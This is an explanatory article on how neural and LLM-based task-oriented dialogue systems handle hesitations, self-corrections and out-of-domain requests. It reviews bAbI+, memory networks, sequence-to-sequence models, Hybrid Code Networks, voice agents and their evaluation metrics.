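# How neural dialogue models fail on noisy and unfamiliar turns

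## Task-oriented chatbots and the turns they are not trained on

A task-oriented dialogue system is a chatbot that completes a defined task through conversation, such as booking a restaurant or changing a flight. Engineers used to write the rules by hand. From the mid-2010s, researchers increasingly trained neural networks on example conversations instead, and more recently they have used large language models (LLMs). The example conversations are nearly all clean data, meaning that the users in them are fluent, cooperative and focused on the task.

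Real users of a chatbot hesitate, correct themselves mid-sentence, ask side questions, and sometimes want something the system cannot do. A turn is one message by the user or the system, and an unseen turn is one of a kind that does not occur in the training conversations. Unseen turns are a case of distribution shift, the machine learning term for a difference between a model's training inputs and the inputs it receives in use.

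### A booking, step by step

Much of the research on this problem starts from the bAbI dialogue tasks, a small collection of restaurant conversations built at Facebook. *Learning End-to-End Goal-Oriented Dialog* (Bordes, Boureau and Weston, 2016) introduced them. In one conversation, the user says hi and then types "may i have a table in paris". The system acknowledges the request and asks about the cuisine, and the user says they love Indian food. The user then answers two more questions, giving a party size of six and a moderate price range. The system says it will look into some options and issues the API call `api_call indian paris six moderate`, a structured database query that contains everything the user asked for.

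Before each response, an end-to-end system reads the dialogue history, meaning all earlier turns, and predicts what should come next. Older systems recorded details such as the location and party size in fields that their designers had fixed in advance. An end-to-end system has no labels showing that "paris" is a location or that the party size is still missing, so it must learn to track these details from the conversations alone. Each system turn in a dialogue provides one training example, which pairs the history with the response that followed. The API call is the hardest response to predict because the history is by then twelve turns long, the location is in the third turn, and the system must pick four words out of everything the two sides have written.

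### Selecting, generating and calling tools

The systems that Bordes and colleagues trained select their response from a list. For the synthetic tasks the list holds 4,212 candidates, namely every system utterance and API call in the data. The simplest trained model of this type gives each candidate $y$ a score against the input $x$:

$$f(x,y) = (Ax)^\top (By)$$

Here $x$ and $y$ are word counts, and the matrices $A$ and $B$ turn each word into a short vector of numbers. Training adjusts the matrices until the correct response outscores randomly drawn wrong ones by a set margin. A system that selects responses can only output sentences on its list. If no sentence on the list means "I didn't understand", the system will answer a message it cannot interpret with one of its regular replies.

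Other systems generate the response word by word, choosing each word based on the history and the words already written, so they can form new sentences. If they can also copy words from the history, they can repeat a restaurant name that never occurred in training. *Disentangling Language and Knowledge in Task-Oriented Dialogs* (2018) uses the bAbI tasks to compare several such models with models that select their responses.

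An LLM agent is a large language model that talks with a user and calls software tools to complete a task. A common test of such agents comes from *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024). The agent plays a customer service worker for an airline or a shop. It receives a written policy (covering, for example, which orders a customer may still change) and a set of tools that read from or write to a database. At each step it either sends the user a message or calls a tool. The customer is a user simulator (a program that plays the user in a test), in this case another language model with a hidden instruction about who it is and what it wants. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) describes the same set-up in current tests. A tool call serves the same purpose as the older API call but can also change data, so a misread request may now cancel an order, whereas the restaurant system would only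 have fetched the wrong list.

With an LLM agent, it is also less clear which turns are unseen. Researchers can search a thousand restaurant dialogues for hesitations, but they cannot search all the text used to train a large language model. That text certainly contains hesitations of every sort, though perhaps few in the middle of a tool-using conversation.

### Where clean conversations come from

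Bordes and colleagues generated Tasks 1 to 5 from templates. For each request, their simulator randomly picks a cuisine, location, price range and party size, and inserts them into sentence patterns. The 43 user patterns include up to four ways of saying the same thing, while the 20 system patterns include only one way of saying each thing.

Task 1 covers the part of the conversation described above, up to the API call. Tasks 2, 3 and 4 add changes to the request, restaurant suggestions in order of rating, and questions about a phone number or address. Task 5 combines these into full conversations, which average 55 utterances against 12 in Task 1, though 24 of the 55 are lines of database output. Each task has 1,000 training dialogues. Each also has a second test set with cities and cuisines that are absent from the training dialogues, so the tasks included unfamiliar words from the beginning,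 but the turns still follow the usual patterns.

Unlike the other tasks, Task 6 comes from telephone calls to working restaurant systems, which Henderson, Thomson and Williams (2014) describe in *The Second Dialog State Tracking Challenge*. The callers were paid workers with assigned searches, and the researchers sometimes assigned a restaurant that did not exist so that the caller would have to change the request. Bordes and colleagues converted transcriptions of the calls to the format of the other tasks. The recorded systems had made mistakes, partly because of speech recognition errors, so the response that a model has to predict in Task 6 may answer something the caller never said.

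In most larger datasets, crowd workers type both sides of the conversation. Budzianowski, Wen and colleagues (2018) collected the roughly 10,000 conversations in *MultiWOZ* with the Wizard-of-Oz method, in which one person plays the user and another, the wizard, plays the system with access to a database. The workers playing users followed instructions. In one sample, the worker had to look for a moderately priced Australasian restaurant near the hotel, try British food if there was none, and make sure to get the reference number. Automatic checks then picked out very short utterances, short dialogues and missing turns, and the team corrected or deleted them all. Workers on a Japanese counterpart, *JMultiWOZ* (2024), read a manual, watched a video and received corrections until they made no more errors. In part of *Taskmaster-1* (2019), a single worker wrote both roles, which leaves little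 room for the two sides to misunderstand each other.

In *Effects of Naturalistic Variation in Goal-Oriented Dialog*, Ganhotra, Moore and colleagues (2020) argue that such instructions produce a "perfect" user who is precise, concise and always correct. In *Revealing User Familiarity Bias in Task-Oriented Dialogue via Interactive Evaluation*, Kim, Shin and colleagues (2023) attribute the problem to users' goals. Benchmark users want only what the system can deliver, as if they already knew it well, whereas a newcomer might ask for a gluten-free restaurant that admits dogs. In *CoPrUS*, Steindl, Schäfer and Ludwig (2024) suspect that payment matters too, because workers who know they are in a study write the dialogue they think is wanted. They present this as an assumption and know of no detailed comparison between Wizard-of-Oz conversations and real ones.

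Clean data is partly a deliberate choice, however. The system in Task 1 asks its questions in a fixed order so that each turn has a single right response to score. Recording people as they use an existing chatbot has its own drawback, as Budzianowski and colleagues point out, because users simplify their language to suit the machine.

LLMs have not removed the problem. Developers now train assistants against language models that play the user, and *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) cites a growing body of work that finds these simulated users' messages predictable, cooperative and well structured. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* when they replaced the simulator with real people.

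### One request in four forms

Researchers add systematic noise to clean conversations, changing them by a fixed, repeatable procedure so that they can measure its effect. This noise can change the request for a table in Paris in four ways.

| Form | What the user types | What the system should do |
|---|---|---|
| Original | May I have a table in Paris? | Acknowledge, then ask about cuisine |
| With a disfluency | May I have a table in London, uhm, no sorry, in Paris? | The same |
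| With segment-level noise | Oh, my mistake. May I have a table in Paris? | The same |
| Replaced by an out-of-domain turn | Will there be frost in Durham next week? | Give the fallback action |
| Followed by an ordinary unseen turn | The original request and then, when the system asks about cuisine, "What kinds are there?" | Answer, then return to the cuisine question |

A disfluency is a hesitation, restart or self-correction within an utterance. In *Challenging Neural Dialogue Models with Natural Data*, Shalyminov, Eshghi and Lemon (2017) added all three to Task 1 and named the result bAbI+. Self-corrections are harder to handle because the turn contains a wrong value as well as the right one. The scoring formula above adds up words and ignores their order, so it gives the same result for "London, no sorry, Paris" and "Paris, no sorry, London". More complex models can keep the order, but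 they still have to learn that "no sorry" cancels the word before it.

Segment-level noise consists of irrelevant words inside an otherwise valid request, which the system should serve normally. Shalyminov and Lee (2018), in *Improving Robustness of Neural Dialog Systems in a Data-Efficient Way*, took these words from Twitter and Reddit posts in which people admit a mistake. The word "sorry" may therefore appear both in this noise, where it cancels nothing, and in a self-correction, where it cancels an earlier choice such as London.

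The question about frost, an example from Shalyminov and Lee, is an out-of-domain (OOD) turn, a request for a task the system was not built for. The system should respond with its fallback action, the reply for requests it cannot serve, such as asking the user to rephrase. Developers cannot collect examples of every possible OOD request, as Shalyminov (2020) notes in *Data-Efficient Methods for Dialogue Systems*, because nobody can list everything else a user might want.

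"What kinds are there?" is a normal question to ask while booking a restaurant, and any waiter could answer it. *NC-Bench* (2026), a test of conversational competence, lists similar turns, including requests for an example or a paraphrase and remarks that close a topic. Whether a turn is unseen depends on the training set. For example, "Instead could it be with french food" is routine in Task 2 but unseen for a model trained only on Task 1.

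A system that gives the fallback action whenever a message looks odd would handle the frost question correctly and get the other three forms wrong. A single figure for robustness to "noise" is therefore of little use unless the reader knows which form the noise took.

### Training and testing on clean or noisy data

Task 6 is harder than Task 1, but it also differs in vocabulary, goals and the system's own errors, so a poor score on it can't be traced to a single cause. Shalyminov, Eshghi and Lemon therefore kept the requests and the correct API calls of Task 1 and changed only the wording of the user's turns. This gave them a clean and a noisy version of the same dialogues, and they could train or test on either.

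| | Test on clean data | Test on noisy data |
|---|---|---|
| **Train on clean data** | Can the model do the task at all? | Does a clean-trained model generalise? |
| **Train on noisy data** | Does practice on noise carry over to tidy speech? | Can the model learn noisy conversations at all? |

Models trained on clean dialogues fail on disfluent speech. This may be because their training data contained no phrases like "no sorry", or because they cannot learn what such phrases mean. Training on noisy data distinguishes the two explanations. If accuracy recovers, the problem was the original training data, and better data would help. If accuracy stays low, either the model is unsuited to such speech or it needs more examples. Finding out which requires varying the number of training dialogues.

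A good score in the bottom right cell may mean only that the model has learned the noise templates, because one program uses the same templates to add noise to both the training and the test dialogues. Shalyminov, Eshghi and Lemon acknowledge that real speech would be more complex and its match with the training data much harder to control. Many experiments fill only the top row, where models are trained on clean data. Ganhotra and colleagues, for example, changed only the test sets, which can show that a model fails to generalise but not whether noisy training would fix the problem.

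### Measures of success

Per-response accuracy is the share of single responses that are correct. Per-dialogue accuracy is the share of conversations in which every response is correct. The two can differ greatly. The Paris booking has seven system responses, and six of them are greetings, acknowledgements and stock questions. On dialogues of this length, a model that got one value wrong in every API call but made no other mistakes would score 86% per response and 0% per dialogue, and no user would get the right list of restaurants. Shalyminov, Eshghi and Lemon therefore report API-call accuracy, the share of final calls that are correct, which they call semantic accuracy.

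For OOD turns, evaluation also measures whether the system gives the fallback action at the right times. Precision is the share of its fallbacks that were right, recall is the share of OOD turns that received one, and the F1 score is their harmonic mean, $2PR/(P+R)$. A system that always fell back would have perfect recall but be useless. Systems that generate responses need other measures because they have no list to choose from. BLEU counts the short word sequences a response shares with a reference response, so it penalizes good paraphrases. Entity F1 scores only items such as names, times and addresses.

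For LLM agents, Yao and colleagues compare the database at the end of the conversation with the one that should have resulted, and check that the agent told the user certain required facts. An agent can pass this test and still break the policy, for example by processing a return before the customer has confirmed it. Because both the agent and the simulated user vary from run to run, they repeat each task and report pass^k, the chance that all of $k$ attempts succeed. With $c$ successes in $n$ runs, the estimate for one task is

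$$\binom{c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

and the score is its average over tasks. An agent that succeeds in six runs out of eight has a pass^1 of 75%, a pass^2 of 54% and a pass^4 of 21%.

Ganhotra and colleagues state falls in accuracy in relative terms, as a percentage of the starting accuracy. A fall from 80% to 40% is a relative fall of 50%, or 40 percentage points. A fall from 10% to 5% is also a relative fall of 50%, but only 5 points. The relative figure is always larger than the figure in points unless the starting accuracy was 100%.

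## Hesitations and self-corrections added to restaurant dialogues

### Building bAbI+

Shalyminov and colleagues made bAbI+ with a program that inserted disfluencies at random into the user's turns in the Task 1 dialogues, using fixed sets of templates. About 40% of user turns received a hesitation ("we will be uhm eight"), 21% a self-correction, and 5% a restart, in which the user breaks off and begins the sentence again. A turn can contain up to three of these changes. The program altered 11,336 utterances in 3,998 dialogues, nearly three per dialogue.

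Some corrections in bAbI+ replace a single word, as in "with french oh no spanish food". Others repeat the whole phrase, as in "with french food uhm sorry with spanish food". Both kinds begin and end within one turn, so users never change their minds in a later turn.

Shalyminov and colleagues call their corrections more conservative than those in real conversation. They cite Julian Hough's 2015 doctoral thesis, which found self-corrections in 20% of turns in everyday talk (from the British National Corpus) and 40% of turns when people worked on a task together (from the Map Task dialogues). The rate in bAbI+ is about the same as in Hough's everyday talk and about half that in his task-oriented talk.

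### The memory network

They tested a memory network, which Bordes and colleagues had already shown could solve Task 1 almost perfectly. *End-To-End Memory Networks* (Sukhbaatar, Szlam and colleagues, 2015) introduced this design and tried it on questions about very short stories, such as where Sam left the apple.

The network stores each earlier utterance as a single vector $m_i$, which combines the vectors of its words. Two extra tokens record who spoke and in which turn. The user's latest message becomes a vector $u$ in the same way. The network then compares $u$ with every stored utterance and converts the results into weights that add up to 1:

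$$p_i = \frac{\exp(u^\top m_i)}{\sum_j \exp(u^\top m_j)}$$

This weighting is a form of attention, a method that lets a network draw more on some parts of its input than on others. The weights go into a sum over the stored utterances,

$$o = \sum_i p_i c_i$$

where $c_i$ is an output vector for utterance $i$. In the bAbI+ experiments $c_i$ comes from the same word vectors as $m_i$, so $o$ is simply a weighted average of the conversation so far. Finally, the network gives each candidate response $y$ the score $(o+u)^\top W(y)$, where $W(y)$ is a vector for the candidate, and selects the highest. It can also repeat the reading step with $o+u$ in place of $u$. Each reading is called a hop, and the main experiments used one.

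The API call is hard for this design. The system has just said that it will look into some options, and the user's latest turn is only a marker for silence, so the vector $u$ contains nothing about the request. All four values have to come from the single average $o$. In a clean dialogue, the average contains one value for each slot (each field of the API call, such as the cuisine), and only one candidate call matches all four. The turn "with indian food no sorry with spanish food" puts two cuisines into the average. Because the network weights whole utterances, it cannot give "spanish" more weight than "indian", and two candidate calls may fit about equally well.

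Word order could break the tie. Sukhbaatar and colleagues offer a variant, position encoding, that multiplies each word's vector by weights that depend on the word's place in the sentence. For word $j$ of $J$, the weight on component $k$ of a vector with $d$ components is

$$l_{kj} = \left(1-\frac{j}{J}\right) - \frac{k}{d}\left(1-\frac{2j}{J}\right)$$

Words near the start contribute mostly to the low-numbered components and words near the end to the high-numbered ones, so the network can in principle learn to favour the later of two values. Bordes and colleagues added up the word vectors without this weighting. Shalyminov and colleagues copied most of Bordes and colleagues' settings but describe an encoding that preserves word order, so their network probably had the information needed to identify the later value.

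### Accuracy with clean and noisy training

When trained on clean dialogues, the memory network got 100% of the API calls right on clean test dialogues but 28% on bAbI+. Training it on bAbI+ instead raised its bAbI+ accuracy to 53% and lowered its accuracy on clean dialogues only slightly, to 99%.

In a companion paper, *Bootstrapping incremental dialogue systems from minimal data*, the same team (Eshghi, Shalyminov and Lemon, 2017) attributes the 28% to the wrong values that self-corrections introduce. The system's other replies were barely affected because they do not depend on which cuisine or city the user names. A network trained on only five clean dialogues chose 73% of responses correctly on both clean and disfluent test dialogues, but got almost no API calls right on either.

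A rough calculation supports their diagnosis. A Task 1 dialogue has five user turns on average. If each has a 21% chance of containing a correction, about 31% of dialogues contain none ($0.79^5$). A network that failed on every dialogue with a correction and no others would therefore score about 31%, close to the observed 28%. A network that picked at random between the two values in each correction would score about 57% ($0.895^5$), or somewhat less, since one turn can contain two corrections. The network scored roughly that, 53%, after training on bAbI+, so it may have learned almost nothing from 1,000 noisy dialogues about which value to keep.

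Shalyminov and colleagues had expected better results because they predicted that attention and word order would let the network learn disfluent dialogues with an insignificant loss of accuracy, although they also thought this would take a lot more data. To find out how much, they generated larger training sets and searched for the best number of hops and vector length for each size.

| bAbI+ training dialogues | API-call accuracy on the training set (%) | API-call accuracy on the test set (%) |
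|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 72 | 53 |
| 2,000 | 72.5 | 57.5 |
| 5,000 | 72.7 | 60.7 |
| 10,000 | 72.8 | 65.8 |
| 50,000 | 82.6 | 78.2 |
| 100,000 | 83.3 | 80.5 |

They conclude that the network can learn to process disfluencies in principle but needs an impractical amount of data. This seems right in practice, because a developer would have to record and transcribe real dialogues. The extra dialogues here were new noisy versions of the same original conversations, which a program can produce without limit.

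A shortage of data does not explain the middle column well, though. With 100,000 dialogues, the network still got one in six API calls wrong on the dialogues it had trained on, and its test accuracy was only three points lower. More dialogues of the same kind could close that three-point gap but would probably not remove the other errors, which suggests a limit in the network or in how the team trained it. The team also made 100 passes through the data regardless of its size, so the network was adjusted a hundred times as often with the largest training set as with the smallest, and some of the improvement may come from this longer training. The team reports training accuracies of 67% and 72% for what appears to be the same set-up on the same 1,000 dialogues, so single runs probably vary by several points and small differences between results mean little.

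### A parser that backtracks

The team also tested DyLan, a parser based on the linguistic theory Dynamic Syntax. DyLan reads a dialogue word by word, treating each word as an instruction to extend a partial representation of the meaning, and keeps a graph of all the states it has passed through. When it reaches the correction in "with italian yeah sorry with spanish cuisine", it goes back along the graph to a state that the new words can continue from and parses them there. Spanish then replaces Italian as the cuisine.

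DyLan parsed every dialogue in both datasets without training on either. In 100% of the dialogues, clean and disfluent, its final representation contained all the values in the correct API call and no wrong ones.

The system needed a partly hand-built grammar. Earlier work had derived the grammar automatically from speech addressed to children, but that speech lacked some of the words and constructions people use to book restaurants. One author therefore extended the grammar until it covered the bAbI dialogues, including long strings of prepositional phrases and short answers to questions.

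A reviewer objected that the result is trivial because DyLan is a carefully tuned rule-based system. The authors replied that they had added no rules for disfluencies. The grammar already included the mechanism for self-corrections, and the same parser works in other domains. The objection is fair for the clean dialogues, since Bordes and colleagues point out that anyone can write rules that solve Tasks 1 to 5 perfectly. The reply is more convincing for bAbI+, because the theory dealt with self-corrections before bAbI+ existed. Still, the people who extended the grammar also wrote the noise templates, and the grammar covered every word in the test.

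The 100% also measures only the parser. Eshghi and colleagues built a complete system around DyLan, called BABBLE, which learns from example dialogues how to respond in each state of the conversation. After training on five clean dialogues, BABBLE predicted 74% of responses correctly on clean test dialogues and 65% on bAbI+. The memory network scored 73% on both, so it did better than BABBLE on disfluent dialogues by this measure, although it got the API calls wrong.

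Shalyminov later compared the two approaches in his 2020 thesis. He considers grammar-based models efficient when there are only a few example dialogues, but limited by how hard it is to write a grammar that covers free conversation. A neural model needs only a representative dataset to move to a new domain or language. The rest of his thesis is about neural models.

### The same test with a sequence-to-sequence model

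A year after bAbI+ appeared, Hupkes, Bouwmeester and Fernández (2018) obtained a very different result in *Analysing the potential of seq-to-seq models for incremental interpretation*. They trained sequence-to-sequence models, which generate the response using two networks. The encoder reads the dialogue history, updating a vector called its hidden state after each word. The decoder then writes the response word by word. In the version with attention, the decoder computes new weights over the encoder's hidden states for each word it writes, so it can draw on one part of the conversation for the cuisine and another for the party size.

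| Training data | Test data | Memory network | Sequence-to-sequence with attention | Sequence-to-sequence without attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Clean | 100 | 100 | 0.02 |
| Clean | bAbI+ | 28 | 50.4 | 0 |
| bAbI+ | Clean | 99 | 99.2 | 0.2 |
| bAbI+ | bAbI+ | 53 | 98.7 | 0.2 |

*API calls with all values correct (%)*

When its training data resembled the test data, the model without attention got every reply right except the API calls. It got between 58% and 81% of the words in those calls right, but it almost never got a whole call right, even on clean dialogues.

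A model with attention reached near-perfect accuracy after training on only 1,000 bAbI+ dialogues, so not all neural models need tens of thousands of dialogues to learn these self-corrections. This is consistent with the result for the memory network. Hupkes and colleagues changed several things at once, so their result does not show which difference between the two models was responsible.

The most obvious difference is that the memory network selects a complete API call using one average over whole utterances, while the sequence-to-sequence model generates the call one value at a time and can attend to a single word. Its hidden state at "spanish" may also reflect the "no sorry" before it, because the encoder reads the words in order. This could well explain the gap, but the two groups also used different training algorithms, and Hupkes and colleagues trained until accuracy stopped improving,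 whereas the memory network got 100 passes. Separating these causes would require giving a memory network attention over single words, or training one for longer, while changing nothing else.

The model that Hupkes and colleagues trained did better even though its test was harder. It had to write every word of the call correctly, whereas the memory network chose from a list of candidates that always included the right call.

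Both models failed after clean training, but the set-ups again differed. Shalyminov and colleagues put the noise words into the vocabulary from the start. After clean training, words such as "uhm" still had their initial random vectors, which went into the sums that represent the user's turns. Hupkes and colleagues replaced every word that had not occurred in training with the same placeholder, so their clean-trained model could not tell a hesitation such as "uhm" from a word such as "sorry" that signals a correction. The difference between 28% and 50.4% may therefore reflect the treatment of unknown words as much as the choice of model. In both experiments, a model trained only on fluent users got half or more of its API calls wrong when users corrected themselves at this rate.

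### Errors after clean training

Hupkes and colleagues then examined the mistakes of their clean-trained model on bAbI+. The model got 91.5% of the ordinary replies right, and every error was a skip ahead in the script. About 83% of these errors came at the start of a dialogue. If the user says good morning, hesitates and says it again, the model leaves out its greeting and replies "I'm on it", which makes sense only after a request. Disfluencies lengthen the average user turn from 4.8 to 7.6 words, and the model seems to treat a long opening message as a request because greetings in the training data are short. Hesitations, restarts and self-corrections all caused such errors.

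Before each response, the researchers gave the model the correct history, not its own earlier replies, so the skipped replies did not cause the wrong API calls. In real use, a wrong reply would stay in the conversation, and the experiment cannot measure how much further damage it would do.

The wrong API calls came from self-corrections. The same model had nearly perfect accuracy on dialogues that contained only hesitations and restarts. This means that long turns and unknown words don't cause wrong API calls when each slot has only one value.

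In one example, the user gives two values for the same slot, the second correcting the first. The user asks for a reservation "for six oh no eight", breaks off, and starts again with a reservation for eight. In the same sentence, the user asks for "a moderate price range no in a cheap price range" and names Madrid. Two turns later, the user says they love British food.

| Slot | Values the user mentions, in order | Correct value | Value in the model's API call |
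|---|---|---|---|
| Cuisine | British | British | British |
| Location | Madrid | Madrid | Madrid |
| Party size | six, eight, eight | eight | six |
| Price range | moderate, cheap | cheap | cheap |

The decoder writes the call one word at a time. The history contains only one cuisine and one location, and the attention weights fall on those words. For the party size, most of the weight falls on "six", even though the user mentions eight twice, including last. For the price range, the weight falls on the second value, "cheap", which is correct. The result is `api_call british madrid six cheap`. Three of the four values are correct, but the returned list of restaurants is useless because each restaurant in this simulated world has tables for only one party size.

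The model would not have produced this call by always taking the first value, which would have given a moderate price, or by always taking the last, which would have given eight people. Hupkes and colleagues conclude that the model seems to choose at random, and their figures fit this. It got 50.4% of calls entirely right, close to the rate for random choice, which is at most 57%. It also got 90.1% of the individual words in its API calls right. Each call has five words, including `api_call` itself, so this is what one would expect if a typical failed call contained one wrong value.

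The researchers averaged the attention weights across the whole test set for each word that can appear in an API call. After training on clean dialogues, the model often attended to the placeholder for unknown words while writing a value, and also to irrelevant words such as "hello", "a" and "in". After training on bAbI+, it no longer attended to these irrelevant words. Hupkes and colleagues suggest that disfluencies in the training data help a model to distinguish words that matter from words that don't. That is plausible, but the weights show only where the decoder drew its information from, not whether the stray attention caused the errors. The near-perfect score on hesitations and restarts also suggests that unknown words alone did little harm.

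### Corrections without "sorry"

Every self-correction and restart in bAbI+ contains an editing term, a phrase such as "oh no" or "sorry" that signals the change. But Hupkes and colleagues cite Hough's finding that only 18.5% of the self-corrections in Switchboard, a collection of telephone conversations, contain one. A model that had only learned to react to "sorry" would therefore fail on most real corrections.

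To test this, they used the bAbI+ team's published code, *Augmentation scripts for the bAbI Dialog Tasks dataset*, to make one version of bAbI+ with editing terms in 20% of corrections and restarts and another with none. The model trained on the original bAbI+ scored 100% on the original test dialogues, 98% on those with few editing terms and 97% on those with none. Models trained with few or no editing terms scored 94% to 95% on test dialogues of the same kind. So editing terms seem to help more in training than in testing.

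These percentages appear to cover all the system's responses, not just the API calls, so the losses on API calls may be larger than they look. A Task 1 dialogue has about seven system responses, of which one is the API call. If all the errors were in API calls, an overall score of 97% would mean that about 79% of the calls were right, and 94% would mean about 58%. The result shows that the model can handle many corrections without "sorry", but it doesn't show that such corrections are easy.

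The model may also have learned to use the last value that the user mentions for each slot, without learning what a correction is. In bAbI+ that value is always right, so this rule would make no mistakes. It would fail on a user who says "Paris, not London", a form that bAbI+ does not contain.

Newer datasets vary the corrections more. In *SpokenUS*, Lee, Pyo and colleagues (2026) built a collection of 52,390 spoken task dialogues with 118,377 disfluencies. They placed the disfluencies close to slot values, because speakers hesitate more when they give precise information such as a name or phone number. Some corrections have no editing term ("book it for Monday, Tuesday"), and others come a turn later, as when a user who has asked for a table for two says "Actually, three".

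### Looking for corrections in the hidden states

Hupkes and colleagues also asked whether the model trained on bAbI+ represents the structure of a self-correction internally. In "for six, I mean, eight", linguists call "six" the reparandum (the part being replaced), "I mean" the editing term and "eight" the repair. The researchers labelled these parts in the dialogues, then trained small classifiers, often called probes, to predict from the encoder's hidden state whether the word it had just processed belonged to one of them.

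| Part | Precision in self-corrections (%) | Precision in restarts (%) | Recall in self-corrections (%) | Recall in restarts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reparandum | 15.0 | 27.4 | 89.4 | 92.6 |
| Editing term | 37.3 | 55.7 | 99.4 | 99.2 |
| Repair | 21.3 | 35.2 | 93.5 | 94.9 |

The probes found nearly all the relevant words but also flagged many others. Only about one in five of the words they labelled as repairs in self-corrections actually were repairs. Low precision is expected for the reparandum, since nobody can know that "six" is a mistake until the speaker corrects it, but it is surprising for editing terms, which occur nowhere else in the dialogues and should be easy to recognise. The researchers conclude that the model does not explicitly represent the structure of disfluencies and gets the API call right by other means.

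Another set of probes tested whether the encoder's hidden state retains what the user has asked for. After the user had named a cuisine, a probe identified it from later hidden states 31% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing among the ten options. The figures were 26% for the location (also ten options), 57% for the price range (three) and 43% for the party size (four). Accuracy was higher in the first few words after the user mentioned a value and then dropped quickly. To check whether the information had moved to a different part of the hidden state, the researchers trained probes only on later words, but these did no better.

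So the information stays near the words that expressed it, rather than accumulating in the encoder as a running record of the request. The decoder has to retrieve it through attention when writing the API call. This is consistent with the failure of the model without attention.

The decoder can write an API call at any point in the conversation. Hupkes and colleagues prompted it to do so after every user turn by adding the words that normally come just before a call, and scored only the slots that the user had already filled. On disfluent dialogues, 99.8% of these early calls were correct after training on bAbI+, compared with 66.6% after training on clean dialogues. However, the model trained on bAbI+ produced a call for only 86% of the prompts on disfluent dialogues, and the 99.8% figure excludes the rest.

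### Self-corrections in speech

All these models received each user turn as finished text, including any correction. A voice agent may act before the user has finished speaking. For *Full-Duplex-Bench-v3*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026) recorded 12 people making 100 requests with natural disfluencies and played the recordings to six voice agents that could call tools. In one recording, the user asks for a flight to Rome on June 1, then changes the destination to Milan and the date to June 3. Gemini Live 3.1 searched for flights to Rome because it called the tool more than two seconds before the user had finished. A pipeline of separate speech recognition and language models also searched for Rome, because its speech recogniser finalised the transcript before the correction came and the language model, GPT-4o, never received the word "Milan". Only GPT-Realtime got the whole request right.

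Across all the self-corrections, GPT-Realtime completed 59% of the tasks, compared with 60% overall, and the pipeline completed 18%, compared with 45% overall. Lin and colleagues describe self-corrections as the hardest challenge for these agents, but the results clearly support this only for the pipeline. The sample is also small. The benchmark has 21 self-correction scenarios, and the published rates correspond to ten successes out of 17 for GPT-Realtime and three out of 17 for the pipeline.

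Disfluencies cause problems even when the transcript is complete. *Mind the Pause* (2026) found that LLMs did worse at answering questions and translating when speech transcripts contained natural disfluencies, across several languages and models.

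## Requests from other domains inserted into a dialogue, and turn dropout

In the disfluency experiments, users stumbled over their requests but always wanted a restaurant. Shalyminov and Lee tested what happens when the user asks a restaurant system about something else, such as the weather or a bus. The system should then respond with the fallback action, and it has to recognise when to do so after training only on restaurant conversations.

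### Building the test dialogues

Shalyminov and Lee changed only the test dialogues of bAbI Task 6, which come from telephone calls to working restaurant systems. At any point in a dialogue, their program starts a run of requests from other domains with probability 0.2. After each inserted request it adds another with probability 0.4, so a run contains $1/(1-0.4)$, or about 1.7, requests on average. When the run ends, the original dialogue resumes, and the program adds an apology, which is the segment-level noise, to the user's next valid request. Using other values for the two probabilities did not significantly change the results.

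People wrote all the inserted text, which includes 5,196 requests from other domains and 1,201 apologies. The requests come from three existing collections: 1,198 about booking travel, 3,030 about calendars, weather and directions, and 968 about buses. The program uses only the first message of each source conversation, because later messages are often fragments that make no sense alone.

In one of the resulting dialogues, the system gives its usual welcome and the user asks for a trip from Detroit in the second half of August, on a budget of $3,200. The correct response is "Sorry I didn't catch that. Could you please repeat?" The user then asks about frost in Durham, and the correct response is the same. Finally, the user writes "So sorry man I want a moderately priced restaurant" and adds that it should be in the west of town. The system should ignore the apology and issue an API call.

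A real user who hears "could you please repeat?" would probably repeat the question, but this user moves on from holidays to the weather. The inserted requests also have little to do with restaurant booking, which makes them easier to detect. *Out-of-domain Detection for Natural Language Understanding in Dialog Systems* (2019) found that out-of-domain requests are harder to detect when they resemble valid ones, so a question about parking near the restaurant would probably be a harder test than one about frost.

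### The Hybrid Code Network

In *Hybrid Code Networks*, Williams, Asadi and Zweig (2017) combined a neural network with code written by the developer. In a Hybrid Code Network (HCN), the neural network chooses what kind of reply to give, and the code handles the details. For Task 6, the code finds cuisines, areas and price ranges by matching the user's words against a list, and keeps the latest value of each. It also turns the system's replies into templates with gaps for names and places. The network therefore chooses from 58 actions, whereas the memory network that Bordes and colleagues trained on Task 6 chose from 2,406 complete responses.

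The network handles each user message in three steps. It first turns the message $x_t$, which has $N$ words, into a vector:

$$u_t = \left[\mathrm{bow}(x_t)\,;\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e(x_i)\right]$$

The first part, $\mathrm{bow}(x_t)$, is a "bag of words", which records the words in the message but not their order. The second part is the average of the word vectors $e(x_i)$, which also ignores word order. The developer takes these vectors from a model already trained on a large body of text. Words with similar meanings have similar vectors, so the network can partly interpret a word that never occurred in its training dialogues.

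The second step updates a running summary of the dialogue:

$$h_t = \mathrm{LSTM}(h_{t-1},\,[u_t;\,a_{t-1};\,s_t])$$

An LSTM (long short-term memory) is a recurrent network, which reads a sequence step by step and carries a hidden state forward. Here each step is a whole turn. The LSTM receives the message, the previous system action $a_{t-1}$, and context features $s_t$ from the developer's code, such as which slots have a value and whether the last API call found any restaurants.

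Finally, the network gives every action a probability:

$$P(a_t) = \mathrm{softmax}(Wh_t + b)$$

Softmax is the same conversion that gives the memory network its attention weights. The HCN then takes the most probable action.

Shalyminov and Lee also tested two versions with a different first step. The hierarchical HCN replaces the averaged word vectors with a second LSTM that reads the message word by word, so it can learn from word order. The variational HCN also reads word by word, but compresses the message into eight numbers, drawn at random from a normal distribution whose mean and spread depend on the message. During training, it has to predict from these numbers which words the message contained. Both versions still feed the bag of words into the network that reads whole turns.

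### Zero per cent on foreign requests

After training on the original dialogues, the HCN chose 55.7% of responses correctly on the original test and 43.8% on the test with insertions. It scored 0% on the OOD turns themselves.

The starting figure is low for reasons unrelated to unusual users. Williams and colleagues had reported 55.6%, the best result on Task 6 at the time, with only 1.3% of whole dialogues correct. They note that the organisers of the original challenge deliberately used different dialogue systems for the training and test calls, so a perfect imitation of the training systems would still get some responses wrong. Bordes and colleagues add that the recorded systems varied the order of their questions, and the test counts only the recorded system's response as correct.

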